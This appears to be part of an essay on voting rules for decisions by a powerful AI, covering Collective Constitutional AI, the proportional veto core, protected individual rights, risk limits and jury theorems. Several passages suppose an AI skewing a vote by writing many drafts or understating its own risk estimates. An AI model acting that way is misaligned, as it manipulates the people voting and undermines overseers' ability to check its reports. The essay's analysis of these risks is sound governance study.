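Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis in 2023 to choose principles for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, the two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region.

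The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, or about 34 per person. Polis divided them into two opinion groups. Anthropic's staff took the statements that had enough support in both groups, removed duplicates, and reworded the rest as instructions to a model to form a "public constitution". It excluded statements that divided the groups, such as one that an AI should put the common good before individual rights. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own.

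Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the model trained on the public list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The experiment shows that a company can turn a public vote into training instructions without making the model noticeably less capable. It doesn't show that the public list protects minorities. In a sample of 1,000 people, a minority that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members and is unlikely to form a separate group. A similar sample of the whole world would most likely include nobody from a people of one million.

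Ordinary practice has not changed much since then. The Collective Intelligence Project has tested public "alignment assemblies", but a few decision-makers still typically make the important design choices, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. Halpern and colleagues write that many developers reduce annotators' judgments of two responses to a majority vote before training and treat the disagreement as noise. Training then treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

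Group-wise agreement would also be harder to use for a binding world vote than for a list of principles. If humanity consisted of 1,000 recognised groups and each independently had a 1% chance of refusing, all of them would agree about once in 23,000 attempts. In a group of one million, 500,001 members could block a plan for everyone else, and the other 499,999 would have no protection from that majority. Someone would also have to decide which groups count. Dividing people by country, religion or occupation would give different groups a veto, and a government could try to create friendly groups to gain more vetoes.

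### The proportional veto core

The proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues use to choose common statements covers groups of every size without naming any of them in advance.

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the idea, called the proportional veto core, in 1981. In its simplest form, which weights all options equally, a group of voters can exclude an option if every member prefers all the options in some set to it, and the set's share of the options plus the group's share of the voters is more than 100%. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can exclude.

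With 10 voters and 10 options, a group of three has 30% of the votes. Its members must all prefer the same set of options, and that set must make up more than 70% of the weight, which means at least eight options. Each voter added to the group lowers this minimum by one option.

| Voters in the group | Options that all of them must prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, which is impossible because there are only nine others |
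| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

Suppose ten voters must choose among ten cooling plans, numbered from mildest to strongest. Three voters from a monsoon region prefer the milder of any two plans, and the other seven prefer the stronger. Under the veto rule, the three can exclude their two least favorite plans, 9 and 10, and the seven can exclude their six least favorite, 1 to 6. That leaves plans 7 and 8, which are still near the seven's end of the range. Majority rule would have chosen plan 10, the worst one for the three.

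Moulin used a voting procedure to show that at least one option always survives when the number of options is finite. In the version that Chooi and colleagues use, there is one more option than there are voters, and each voter in turn crosses out the remaining option she likes least. No group can exclude the one option left at the end, because each member crossed out a different option that she liked less, so too few options remain that the whole group could prefer to it.

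Because an AI can write endless drafts, Chooi and colleagues weight each kind of statement by its chance of appearing when a language model writes a draft, instead of counting options. They also add a tolerance, ε, to the share of options that a group must prefer in order to reject one, because with infinitely many options there may be none that every group accepts. With a tolerance of 5%, about 60 random drafts have a 95% chance of including an acceptable one, but identifying which one is acceptable takes many more.

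For each of six political topics, they generated 100 statements and 100 fictional voters with detailed profiles, then gave each voting method only 20 of each. They measured the smallest tolerance at which no group of the 100 voters could exclude the chosen statement, so lower figures are better.

A veto-based method averaged at most 0.14% on every topic. On abortion, the hardest topic for most methods, it averaged 0.08%, compared with 0.75% for the Borda count and 1.08% for the Schulze rule, which the Habermas machine uses. Plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins, averaged 8.65% and did worse than picking a statement at random on all six topics. The methods ranked in the same order on real preference data, such as election data, when they had all the votes as input.

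The team also let a chatbot write the common-ground statement itself. It did well when the voters were a mixed group and badly when they were all conservative. These are its results on abortion:

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Chatbot that saw 20 voters' profiles | 0.30% | 10.65% |
| Chatbot that saw 20 statements and how voters ranked them | 0.30% | 19.80% |
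| Chatbot that saw only the topic | 1.03% | 27.75% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 17.51% |

Chooi and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that developers train chatbots to suit the general population. The result counts against letting an AI replace a vote with its own prediction of what people would accept, because the prediction was worst for a group that differed from the average. A chatbot also played the voters, so the gap might be larger or smaller with real conservatives. The veto method kept its advantage because it asked the simulated voters instead of predicting what they would accept.

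### Acting or waiting

The proportional veto core works best when people are choosing among many ways of doing something. For a consequential AI decision, they usually also have to decide whether to act at all. When the only options are acting and waiting, the rule is just another threshold.

Let w be the weight given to waiting, so that acting has a weight of 1 − w, and let s be the share of people who prefer to act. By the definition, the supporters can exclude waiting if the weight of acting is greater than 1 minus their share:

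1 − w > 1 − s, which means s > w.

The opponents are a share 1 − s of the voters. They can exclude acting if

w > 1 − (1 − s), which means s < w.

The AI may therefore act only if support for acting is at least w, the weight given to waiting. If support is exactly w, neither side can exclude the other's option. Equal weights give a simple majority threshold, and a weight of 95% on waiting gives a 95% threshold. The paper's proofs include a case in which voters split evenly between two options and a small difference in weight decides which one remains.

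So people using the method still have to judge how much protection the default deserves. One apparently neutral way to set the weights is to pick a random person and use her preferred option, as Chooi and colleagues do in their tests. The weight of waiting is then the share of people who prefer it, 1 − s, and the condition becomes s > 1 − s, which is simple majority again.

They also suggest weights that reflect how much people value each option. Each person divides one unit of weight among the options according to their worth to her. Suppose 60% of people slightly favour acting and put 0.55 on it and 0.45 on waiting, while the other 40% put everything on waiting. Waiting then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4, or 0.67, so the lukewarm 60% cannot pass the proposal. This method takes some account of strong feelings, but not enough to protect small groups. Anyone who prefers acting puts at least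 half her weight on it, so waiting can never outweigh the support of more than two-thirds of the people. If 90% want cooler summers and 10% will lose their harvests, the 90% win. A person who would lose her life also gets the same one unit as someone who would lose a pleasant view. People could also exaggerate their preferences to gain influence.

An AI that writes the drafts can also change their weights by writing more drafts. Suppose it offers 99 cooling plans and one option to wait, all with equal weight. Waiting then has a weight of 1%, so people who would rather wait than accept any plan need more than 99% of the votes to exclude the mildest plan. Chooi and colleagues say that voters must broadly accept how the weights are chosen, and the AI whose actions are under discussion shouldn't choose them alone. It would be safer to use the veto rule to pick the best plan, then hold a separate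 vote on whether to carry it out, with a threshold that people have chosen directly.

Even then, the veto rule gives little protection to a people of one million. They can exclude a plan only if all of them prefer more than 99.9875% of the alternatives, by weight, to that plan. If a tenth of the possible plans would ruin their harvests, they could exclude only the worst one in 8,000 of all plans, and the AI could still choose almost any of the other ruinous plans.

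## Which individual rights should no vote be able to override?

A people of one million cannot protect its harvests under a rule that only counts votes, because a million is too small a share of humanity to block anything. The combined rule also includes protected rights, a list of things that an AI may not do to a person without her consent. These rights would let one farmer stop a plan that would ruin her farm, but would give her no power over plans that don't affect her.

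### Two checks on every action

Suppose the list of protected rights has four entries. Without a person's consent, the AI may not injure or kill her, confine her, alter her mind, or take what belongs to her, including the water her crops need. Before acting, the AI works out what its plan would do to each person. If the plan would do one of these things to somebody who refuses, the AI must leave her out, redesign the plan or abandon it, even if 99.9% of voters approve. Every plan must also win 95% of the vote, including plans that affect nobody's rights.

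The easiest solution is to leave someone out of an action where that is possible. An AI can offer a vaccine only to people who want it, but it can't cool the planet without affecting every farm. So a person can stop an action outright only if it would harm them in a listed way and the AI can't leave them out. Nobody could block a voluntary vaccine, but any one of perhaps a few hundred households could block a dam.

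Consent has to come from the person herself, not from those who claim to speak for her group, as in Calhoun's scheme. A right against confinement belongs to each individual, so neither the rest of the world nor her own government can waive it for her.

### A veto over what happens to you

A more generous rule would let each person veto anything that makes the world worse by her own standards. One suggested fix to the parliament of delegates came close to this by letting delegates vote only for options that left nobody worse off than if no superintelligent AI existed.

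Cederborg replied that no options would be left, because two people out of billions are enough to rule them all out. He imagines Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no such AI than let one that neglects this duty decide the world's future. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave refuses to suffer for it. Punishing Dave would make him worse off, and sparing him would make Bob worse off.

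People can disagree in this way without being hostile. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion care about the same pile of stones, which belonged first to a Middle Kingdom temple and later to a New Kingdom one. Each thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the right temple must do so, and each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the wrong temple. Almost everyone else would happily grant either demand, but because the two conflict, a unanimity rule would stop the AI from curing malaria.

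Under a rights layer, neither demand gives anyone a veto, because the AI wouldn't be doing anything to Bob or to the two believers. They can vote against a plan they dislike, and Dave can still refuse punishment. This disadvantages people who care more about a sacred place or an unaltered sky than about anything they own, because they get only one vote each, like everyone else.

Even vetoes over purely personal matters can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no rule can always let at least two people each decide one personal matter and also respect every preference that all members share.

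### Why some things are not up for a vote

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. If 95% of people are sure a treatment would benefit someone who doesn't want it, they may try to persuade her, but they may not have an AI inject her with it. The principle is clearest when a choice mainly affects the person making it, but it gives less protection to a landowner whose refusal leaves a city open to floods.

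In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing rights violations. Suppose a mob will kill ten people unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Punishing him would lead to fewer rights violations, but a side constraint forbids it.

A capable AI that aimed to minimise rights violations might find many occasions to sacrifice one person for several others, each time relying on its own forecasts. Treating rights as constraints rules out these sacrifices, even when the AI forecasts greater harm elsewhere. Nozick left open whether the constraints still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

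The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that a right defeats the usual justification that a policy would make the community as a whole better off. He distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves will have, from their external preferences, about what others should have. A vote to take a minority's land rests on personal preferences if more people want a reservoir there, and on external preferences if the minority's neighbours despise it. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences denies the minority equal concern, and that rights should protect people where such preferences are likely to decide the outcome. He accepted that a government may override a right in order to protect the rights of others or prevent a catastrophe.

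These arguments would produce different lists of rights. Property would be central to Nozick's list, and equal concern and respect to Dworkin's. Mill's would most strongly protect choices about a person's own body and way of life. Under all three, an AI could not torture a minority even if the majority wanted it.

Written rights also matter more with an AI than they do among humans. A majority that mildly dislikes a minority often leaves it alone because persecution takes a lot of resources and might start a civil war. Cederborg points out that a capable AI could remove these deterrents. If 95% of people thought it would be slightly nicer for the other 5% to suffer, a 95% threshold would let them impose that suffering. The AI's rules would have to include the informal restraints that make majority voting tolerable in a democracy.

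### Which wishes the AI may adopt

The rights layer restricts what an AI does, while Cederborg proposes protecting people earlier, when the AI is forming its goals. In his version of the parliament, a wish about a person would count only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish for Steve to suffer fails both tests, so their delegates couldn't threaten him with it, and Steve's delegate would have no reason to accept a lesser punishment. Cederborg calls this giving each person meaningful influence over how the AI adopts preferences that refer to her.

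Arbital reserves coherent extrapolated volition for designers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated goal. Cederborg worries about what happens if that confidence is justified but the goal is bad. A clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would look for ways around any restriction on its methods. Steve's safety therefore depends mostly on what the AI wants for him, and he is only one of billions of people with a say in that.

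Cederborg argues that no AI that does what humanity as a group wants can give people this influence. In the example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who does, while everyone else wants him to stop being that kind of person. The group disagrees about nothing else, and nobody, including Dave, thinks that altering him would violate his rights. An AI that carries out the group's will must change Dave, even though giving him influence over wishes about himself would require leaving him alone. Under the combined rule, changing Dave would easily win 95% of the vote, but the entry on minds would prevent it.

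One objection is that it would be simpler to exclude fanatics, or to trust that nobody would still want to torture heretics after thinking it through. But such wishes may be more common than this objection assumes. *What is malevolence?*, a report on dark personality traits, cites survey results in which more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would want on reflection, though.

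Cederborg mainly replies that his argument doesn't depend on fanatics, because if Steve has no influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, he has no reason to expect it to help him rather than hurt him. This goes too far, since most people wish strangers mildly well, and Steve could reasonably expect an AI built from their wishes to do the same. But he could lose so much if he were wrong that he would still have good reason to insist on some influence.

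The wording causes more difficulty. Someone who wants Steve punished to save his soul may sincerely care about his well-being, so the first test would allow the kind of coercion Mill objected to. A fanatic could also say he has no wish about Steve and only wants the AI to be ethical, meaning it should punish heretics. Cederborg himself makes this point against proposals to filter out only the wish to cause suffering. His own rule would have to classify wishes by how they would affect Steve, however people worded them. He accepts that many cases will be unclear, and claims only that this kind of influence is necessary for safety and far from sufficient.

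Another objection is that the rule imposes its designers' values, which is why Yudkowsky refused to write a Bill of Rights into his design. Cederborg answers that no neutral alternative exists. Billions of people disagree even about how to settle disagreements, so anyone who combines their wishes into one goal must first pick a method, and each method favours somebody. He concedes that a person who cared above all about making others suffer would have no reason to accept his method.

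Others doubt that Cederborg is examining the right kind of system, because developers are more likely to build AI that follows instructions than AI that acts on everyone's combined wishes. He replies that people might later use the instruction-following system to build the other kind, perhaps in a hurry. Powerful governments would also reject a deal that gave them less than they could take by force, which is a problem for every rule discussed here, whether or not it protects individual rights.

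His test works better for an AI that predicts people's wishes than for one that counts their votes. The first could discard hostile wishes before adding up the rest. A ballot shows only yes or no, so nobody could tell which votes came from hostile wishes. In a real vote, the protection has to apply to what the AI would do, as the rights layer does.

### Six cases

The table compares three rules, using the illustrative list of four rights. In every case, if a proposal fails, the AI does nothing.

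| Case | Unanimity | 95% threshold alone | 95% threshold plus rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person objects to a cure that she need not take | Nobody gets the cure | Everyone who wants it gets it | Everyone who wants it gets it |
| One person withholds her vote until the others pay her | She can block the plan | She can't | She can't |
| 97% vote to seize the property of the other 3% | The 3% block it | The seizure goes ahead | The 3% block it |
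| Fanatics want the AI to punish heretics | The heretics block it | The fanatics can win by trading votes | The heretics block it |
| A landowner refuses to let a vital project cross her land | She blocks it | The project goes ahead | She blocks it |
| A minority needs help that the others owe it | Anyone can block the help | More than 5% can block it | More than 5% can block it |

The combined rule does well in the first four cases. The woman who objects to the cure can't block it, because nobody is going to give it to her. If a later proposal made the cure compulsory, her right over her own body would protect her, but a threshold alone would not. The hold-out can't block the plan, because it can pass without her vote and does nothing to her that the list forbids. If support barely reached 95%, though, her vote would matter and she could still ask for money.

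In the property case, the vote is two points above the threshold, so only the rights layer protects the 3%. Rights also limit what fanatics can demand for their votes. Suppose 94% of people want a plan to prevent a famine, 1% are fanatics, and 5% are heretics who distrust the plan. Under the threshold alone, the fanatics could offer their votes in return for having the heretics punished, and the package would pass with exactly 95%. Rights rule out this trade, but the fanatics may still vote no out of spite, and then the famine plan fails.

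If no vote can override a landowner's right to refuse a sale, she can hold out for a very high price. Suppose a flood barrier would be worth $1 billion more to a city than it costs to build, and must cross land worth $1 million. Even if 99% of people approve, the owner can demand almost the whole $1 billion, because nobody else's consent can replace hers. If she refuses an offer, the city can't tell whether she wants more money or simply loves the place.

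Projects that cross many properties fare worse. If a railway needs 200 plots, and each owner independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to a fair price, the chance that all of them agree is only about 13%. Rights don't restore a veto to all 8 billion people, but they do require unanimous consent from those whose rights a plan would infringe, with all the problems of unanimity.

When landowners refuse to sell, governments usually turn to compulsory purchase, paying a price that an assessor or a court sets. An AI could do the same if land moved to a separate list of things it may take only with full payment. The city would get its barrier, but the 3% would lose some protection. Having to pay would remove most of the profit from a seizure, but it would not stop a majority that wanted the 3% to live somewhere else. Compulsory purchase would be safer if the AI also had to show that the project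 could not go around the land.

The entry on property could also be too broad. If it covers everything the AI might take, it covers taxes, and any plan that uses public money needs the consent of every taxpayer. Nozick came close to this position, putting taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour. Buchanan and Tullock wanted near-unanimity for changes to rights, but admitted in a chapter published by Econlib that nobody can define property rights once and for all. A narrower entry would forbid the AI to single out a group and take its property, but would leave general taxes to the vote.

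Neglect is harder to address with a list of protected rights. Suppose 2% of people have a disease that the AI could cure with resources that others want for something else. If 80% approve the cure and 20% would rather keep the resources, the cure fails at a 95% threshold, although it would pass easily under a simple majority. The list doesn't help the patients, because the AI has not injured them or taken anything from them.

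Philosophers disagree about whether the list of protected rights should include a right to be helped. Mill wrote that a person can harm others by failing to act, and that society may rightly compel some acts, such as saving a life. Nozick held that the state may not force some citizens to help others. On his view, patients who go without help are unlucky, but the rule does not violate their rights.

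A right to help would also differ from the other entries, which only stop the AI, because it would require the AI to act even after most people had voted no. If the AI judged who was owed what, it could do almost anything in the name of helping someone, and the threshold would no longer restrain it. A court could rule on each claim instead, or the right could cover only a few urgent needs, such as food in a famine. Either way, somebody would have to decide how much the rest of humanity must give up.

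### When every action carries some risk

In these cases, a plan either does something on the list to a person or leaves her alone. Most large actions instead put a small risk on nearly everyone. Suppose a plan gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a side effect. Each person's risk is tiny, but the expected number of deaths is eight, and it is more than 99.9% likely that at least one person will die.

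A right against being killed has to cover some risks of death but not all of them. If it covered every risk, any one of the world's 8 billion people could veto the plan, and a supermajority rule combined with this right would amount to unanimity. But if it covered only certain death, the AI could carry out a plan that had an even chance of drowning a particular village.

Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is still a violation, and found no clear answer in the natural-rights tradition he was defending. He objected to setting a fixed limit on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), because in that tradition stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent, so a limit that allows that risk would also allow stealing a penny.

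Nozick also thought that a society could not remain free if it forbade every action that puts others at risk. He suggested that when people ban a risky activity to protect themselves, they should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. If the same principle applied to AI decisions, people who blocked a slightly risky plan would owe compensation to everyone who would have benefited from it. A few objectors could never pay billions of people, but the idea is a reminder that blocking a plan can also harm people.

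The simplest answer is a limit on the risk that an AI may impose on any person without her consent. The right would then forbid only plans that exceed it. The choice of limit is a choice about deaths:

| Limit on each person's added risk of death (illustrative) | Expected deaths if a plan puts all 8 billion people at the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
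| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

The limit should apply to a person's total risk from everything the AI does over, say, a year, rather than to each plan separately. A thousand plans, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would expose everyone to a risk of about one in a thousand and would be expected to kill about 8 million people. The limit should also take account of the risks that the AI removes. If a cooling plan adds a one-in-a-million risk for a farmer and removes a one-in-10,000 risk of starving, she is safer with it. That comparison has to be made for each person, because an average over everyone would let the AI sacrifice her for people elsewhere.

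Limits on individual risk also fail to distinguish scattered deaths from a common disaster. A plan that kills about 8,000 people at random and a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of humanity expose each person to the same one-in-a-million risk. Anyone who thinks the second plan is worse will want a separate limit on the chance of catastrophe. If the AI proposing a plan also estimates its risks, it can stay under any limit by estimating low, so others need to be able to check its figures.

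Compensation is another answer. The AI could go ahead with a plan that might damage some farms if it first set aside enough money to cover any losses. This works for harms that money can repair, such as one bad harvest, but not for deaths. Nozick also argued that if anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would live in fear even if the payment was generous. People would have the same reason to fear an AI that was allowed to do anything to them as long as it paid.

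A third answer is to keep the list short. It might cover only killing, torture, confinement, altering a person's mind, and depriving her of food or water. It might also apply only when the AI has good reason to think the plan will do one of these to particular people. The list would leave property and small risks to the vote, perhaps with a duty to compensate. Fewer people could obstruct useful projects, but the landowner would lose her veto, and more people would have to trust the other 95%. The list would also contain mistakes, so somebody would need the power to amend it.

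Even a short list of rights would protect people whose monsoon failed, though perhaps only after the cooling had begun. Climate models give different predictions of where rainfall would drop, so the AI could not say beforehand who would lose water, and nobody could invoke the right. Ten years later, rainfall records might show clearly which farmers were losing water, and those farmers would then hold a veto over a programme that the rest of the world had come to depend on. Since a sudden stop would be dangerous, the AI would have to repeat the rights check throughout the programme and prepare, before starting, a way to bring water to farmers who lost it or to wind the cooling down slowly.

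## Is wide agreement evidence that an action is safe?

People may vote against a plan because it would harm them, because it offends them, because they want a payment, or because they think the AI has made a mistake. If its risk estimates are wrong, a cooling plan could hurt even the people who hoped to gain from it. Suppose everyone wants the plan to go ahead if it is safe and to stop if it isn't, and they disagree only about whether it is safe. Their votes are then evidence about its safety, and the best threshold depends on how good that evidence is.

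### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes how likely a majority is to be right when voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

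If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out because different people make them.

If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. When 101 independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voters could be this unreliable about an unfamiliar technology if a dangerous side effect is so counterintuitive that most people miss it.

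### When a wrong yes costs more than a wrong no

Simple majority makes sense when wrongly approving a plan is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. For an AI's decision, approving a dangerous plan may be much worse than rejecting a safe one. In the early 1980s, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best voting rules for cases where one mistake is worse than the other.

A voter who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say yes to a safe plan as to a dangerous one. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 60%, and each no vote divides them by the same number. If k of n people vote yes, the odds change by a factor of

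(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

The exponent is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, so only the lead matters.

Let R be the cost of a wrong yes divided by the cost of a wrong no, multiplied by the odds against safety before anyone votes. If a wrong yes is 100 times as bad and the plan is as likely to be safe as not, R is 100. If a wrong yes is 1,000 times as bad and the odds are 1,000 to one against safety, R is one million. The group should approve the plan when the factor above is at least R. Taking logarithms gives the quota:

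k ≥ n/2 + ln R / (2 ln(p/(1 − p))).

These are illustrative results when p is 60%:

| Voters | R | Yes votes needed | Share of voters | Lead over the no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 51 | 50.5% | 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 57 | 56.4% | 13 |
| 101 | 1,000,000 | 68 | 67.3% | 35 |
| 10,001 | 1,000,000 | 5,018 | 50.2% | 35 |

The lead needed grows with the stakes but doesn't depend on the number of voters. A lead of about 35 votes would be enough even among 8 billion people, or about 350 if each voter were right only 51% of the time.

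A 95% threshold is hard to defend as a test of safety if voters judge independently. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, about 60% will approve a safe plan, and the plan will fail.

Adding voters helps more than raising the percentage needed to pass. If passing takes 68 of 101 votes, a dangerous plan would pass about one time in 40 million, but a safe plan would pass only 8% of the time. If passing takes 5,018 of 10,001 votes, nearly every safe plan would pass and almost no dangerous one would.

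Nitzan and Paroush showed that the best rule weights each independent voter in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time therefore gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. To use such weights, a group would need to know how often each person is right, and nobody has a track record on untried plans.

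### When voters make the same mistake

In a world vote where each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, support for any plan would be almost exactly 60% or 40%. A 95% yes vote would be practically impossible under those assumptions, so if one occurred, either the question was much easier than assumed or many people got their answer from the same source.

Suppose everyone asks the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time, and votes as it advises. Every vote is then unanimous, and a unanimous yes multiplies the odds that the action is safe by nine. If R is 100, a yes from all 8 billion people isn't enough to justify acting.

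A shared mistake also limits how much any vote can prove. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone's sources would miss the flaw in a dangerous plan. A dangerous plan then passes at least 1% of the time, so passing can't multiply the odds of safety by more than 100. If R is one million, passing the vote can never justify the plan, and raising the threshold from 95% to 99.9% won't help. People would have to reduce the 1%, for example by finding evidence from different sources.

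This limit matters for the cooling plan because few people can judge for themselves how the plan would affect rainfall. Most would rely, directly or through the news, on climate models like the twelve that Kravitz and colleagues compared. If those models share a flaw, billions of people will base their votes on the same error.

A high percentage becomes useful when only some of the voters share a source. Suppose 80% of people follow the advice of one AI model and the other 20% judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. These are the shares that would vote yes:

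| Plan | AI's advice | Yes votes (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Approve | 92% |
| Safe | Reject | 12% |
| Dangerous | Approve | 88% |
| Dangerous | Reject | 8% |

If the AI wrongly approves a dangerous plan, a threshold of 75% or 85% lets the plan through. A threshold of 90% stops it and still allows a safe plan that the AI approves. A threshold of 95% stops both plans. So to guard against shared mistakes, the threshold must exceed the share of people who might all be wrong together plus the share of independent voters who happen to agree with them.

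In practice, nobody would know the 80% figure precisely enough to set a threshold between 88% and 92%. Counting the independent voters separately would be more reliable, because 60% of them approve a safe plan and 40% approve a dangerous one, whatever the AI advises. But it's hard to tell who is independent, and the problem is worse if the AI proposing the action also advises the voters.

### When people think about how others will vote

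Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote for what their own evidence suggests. Under unanimity, they may have a reason not to.

Suppose nine people must all approve a plan, and each has private evidence that may be misleading. One of them has evidence that the plan is dangerous. Her vote matters only if the other eight all vote yes, since otherwise the plan fails anyway. If those eight are voting on their own evidence, she should conclude that their eight favourable signs outweigh her unfavourable one and vote yes. The others can reason the same way, so the group may approve a plan even though several members have evidence that it is dangerous.

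In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) developed this argument for juries. They found that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. This contradicts the usual view that requiring unanimity protects the innocent but lets more guilty people go free.

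Not every doubter votes yes in their model. If all of them did, a unanimous yes would say nothing about safety, and a doubter would be better off trusting her own evidence. The model settles where a doubter gains equally from voting yes or no, and doubters vote yes just often enough to keep it there. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, give a formula for how often that is. This table applies it to people whose evidence is right 70% of the time, when safe and dangerous plans are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad:

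| Group size | Doubters who vote yes under unanimity | Dangerous plans that pass under unanimity | Safe plans that fail under unanimity | Either mistake under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 77% | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | 23% | 47% | almost never |

In the group of nine, twice as many dangerous plans pass under unanimity as under majority rule. In the group of 1,001, only about one in every 500 doubters votes no.

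### What people do in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six. They compared majority rule with unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The group decisions fitted the theory less well.

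A later experiment with larger groups, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe's *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), shows how they can differ. A computer chose a blue or a red jar at random and showed each of nine students one ball from it. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. The students voted on which jar it was, without talking, and all of them earned more if the group was right. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. Choosing blue is like approving a plan, and red is like leaving things as they are.

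Over the last 25 of 50 rounds, groups under unanimity were wrong 38.3% of the time and groups under majority rule 12.3%, compared with the 34% and 9.9% that the theory predicted. The unanimity groups almost never chose blue when most of their balls were red. Nearly all their mistakes were choosing red when most of their balls were blue. With five blue balls and four red ones, they chose blue only 4% of the time, while the theory predicted more than 30%.

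The difference came from students who held a red ball. The theory predicted that 77% of their votes would be for blue, but only 53% were. About 31% of students always voted against blue when they had a red ball, and one such student was enough to stop the group from choosing blue. So unanimity protected the group against wrong approvals but also blocked most of the choices the group should have approved.

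That may be a reasonable tradeoff for high-stakes decisions. The experiment gave the same payoff for both kinds of mistake, which favours majority rule. If a wrong yes were 100 times as bad as a wrong no, the quota formula would require eight yes votes out of nine.

### Adding a veto to majority rule

Under unanimity, a person with mild doubts must either approve the plan and hide her doubts or block it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe studied a rule that lets each person vote yes, vote no or veto. A plan passes if enough people vote yes and nobody vetoes it.

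The model has two kinds of voter. Some want the plan to go ahead if it is good and not otherwise. Others oppose it whatever the facts, because it would harm their own interests. Voters of the second kind always veto the plan, so if even one is present it fails under both unanimity and majority rule with a veto. The two rules can give different results only when all voters are of the first kind. In that case, majority rule with a veto lets people express doubts through an ordinary no vote without blocking the plan on their own. With three such voters, each with evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, unanimity leads to the decision their combined evidence supports about 88% of the time, while majority rule with a veto always does.

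Bouton and colleagues prove that, on average, no voter does worse under majority rule with a veto than under unanimity, whatever she knows or wants. The proof assumes that voters settle into the better of two possible voting patterns. In the other, nobody casts a plain no, and the rule works exactly like unanimity. Students in their experiment did settle into the better pattern. With the veto option, they were wrong 12.7% of the time, about as often as under majority rule and a third as often as under unanimity.

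The veto is most useful when one person's evidence can outweigh everyone else's. In another version of the experiment, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, and so were 70% of the balls in the red jar. A red ball was therefore 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. Eight blue balls together favour the blue jar by only 16 to one, so a single red ball should outweigh them. Majority rule, which can't give one person that much influence, was wrong 29.3% of the time. The veto rule was wrong 13.3% of the time and unanimity 10%, but Bouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those two rules.

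Safety checks can work the same way. Someone who finds a fatal flaw in a plan has learned much more than someone who examines it for an hour and sees nothing wrong. But many checks that find nothing wrong can together outweigh one strong warning if they are independent. With the same jars, ten blue balls would narrowly outweigh one red ball.

The United Nations Security Council arrived at a similar rule by reinterpreting the UN Charter. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Bouton and colleagues argue that, on a plain reading of the charter, an abstention by a permanent member should also block a resolution. But the Council came to treat abstention as a way to withhold support without vetoing. Between 1946 and 1997, it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without yes votes from all five permanent members. In December 1973, it passed one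 on which all five abstained.

### How well a vote on AI would fit

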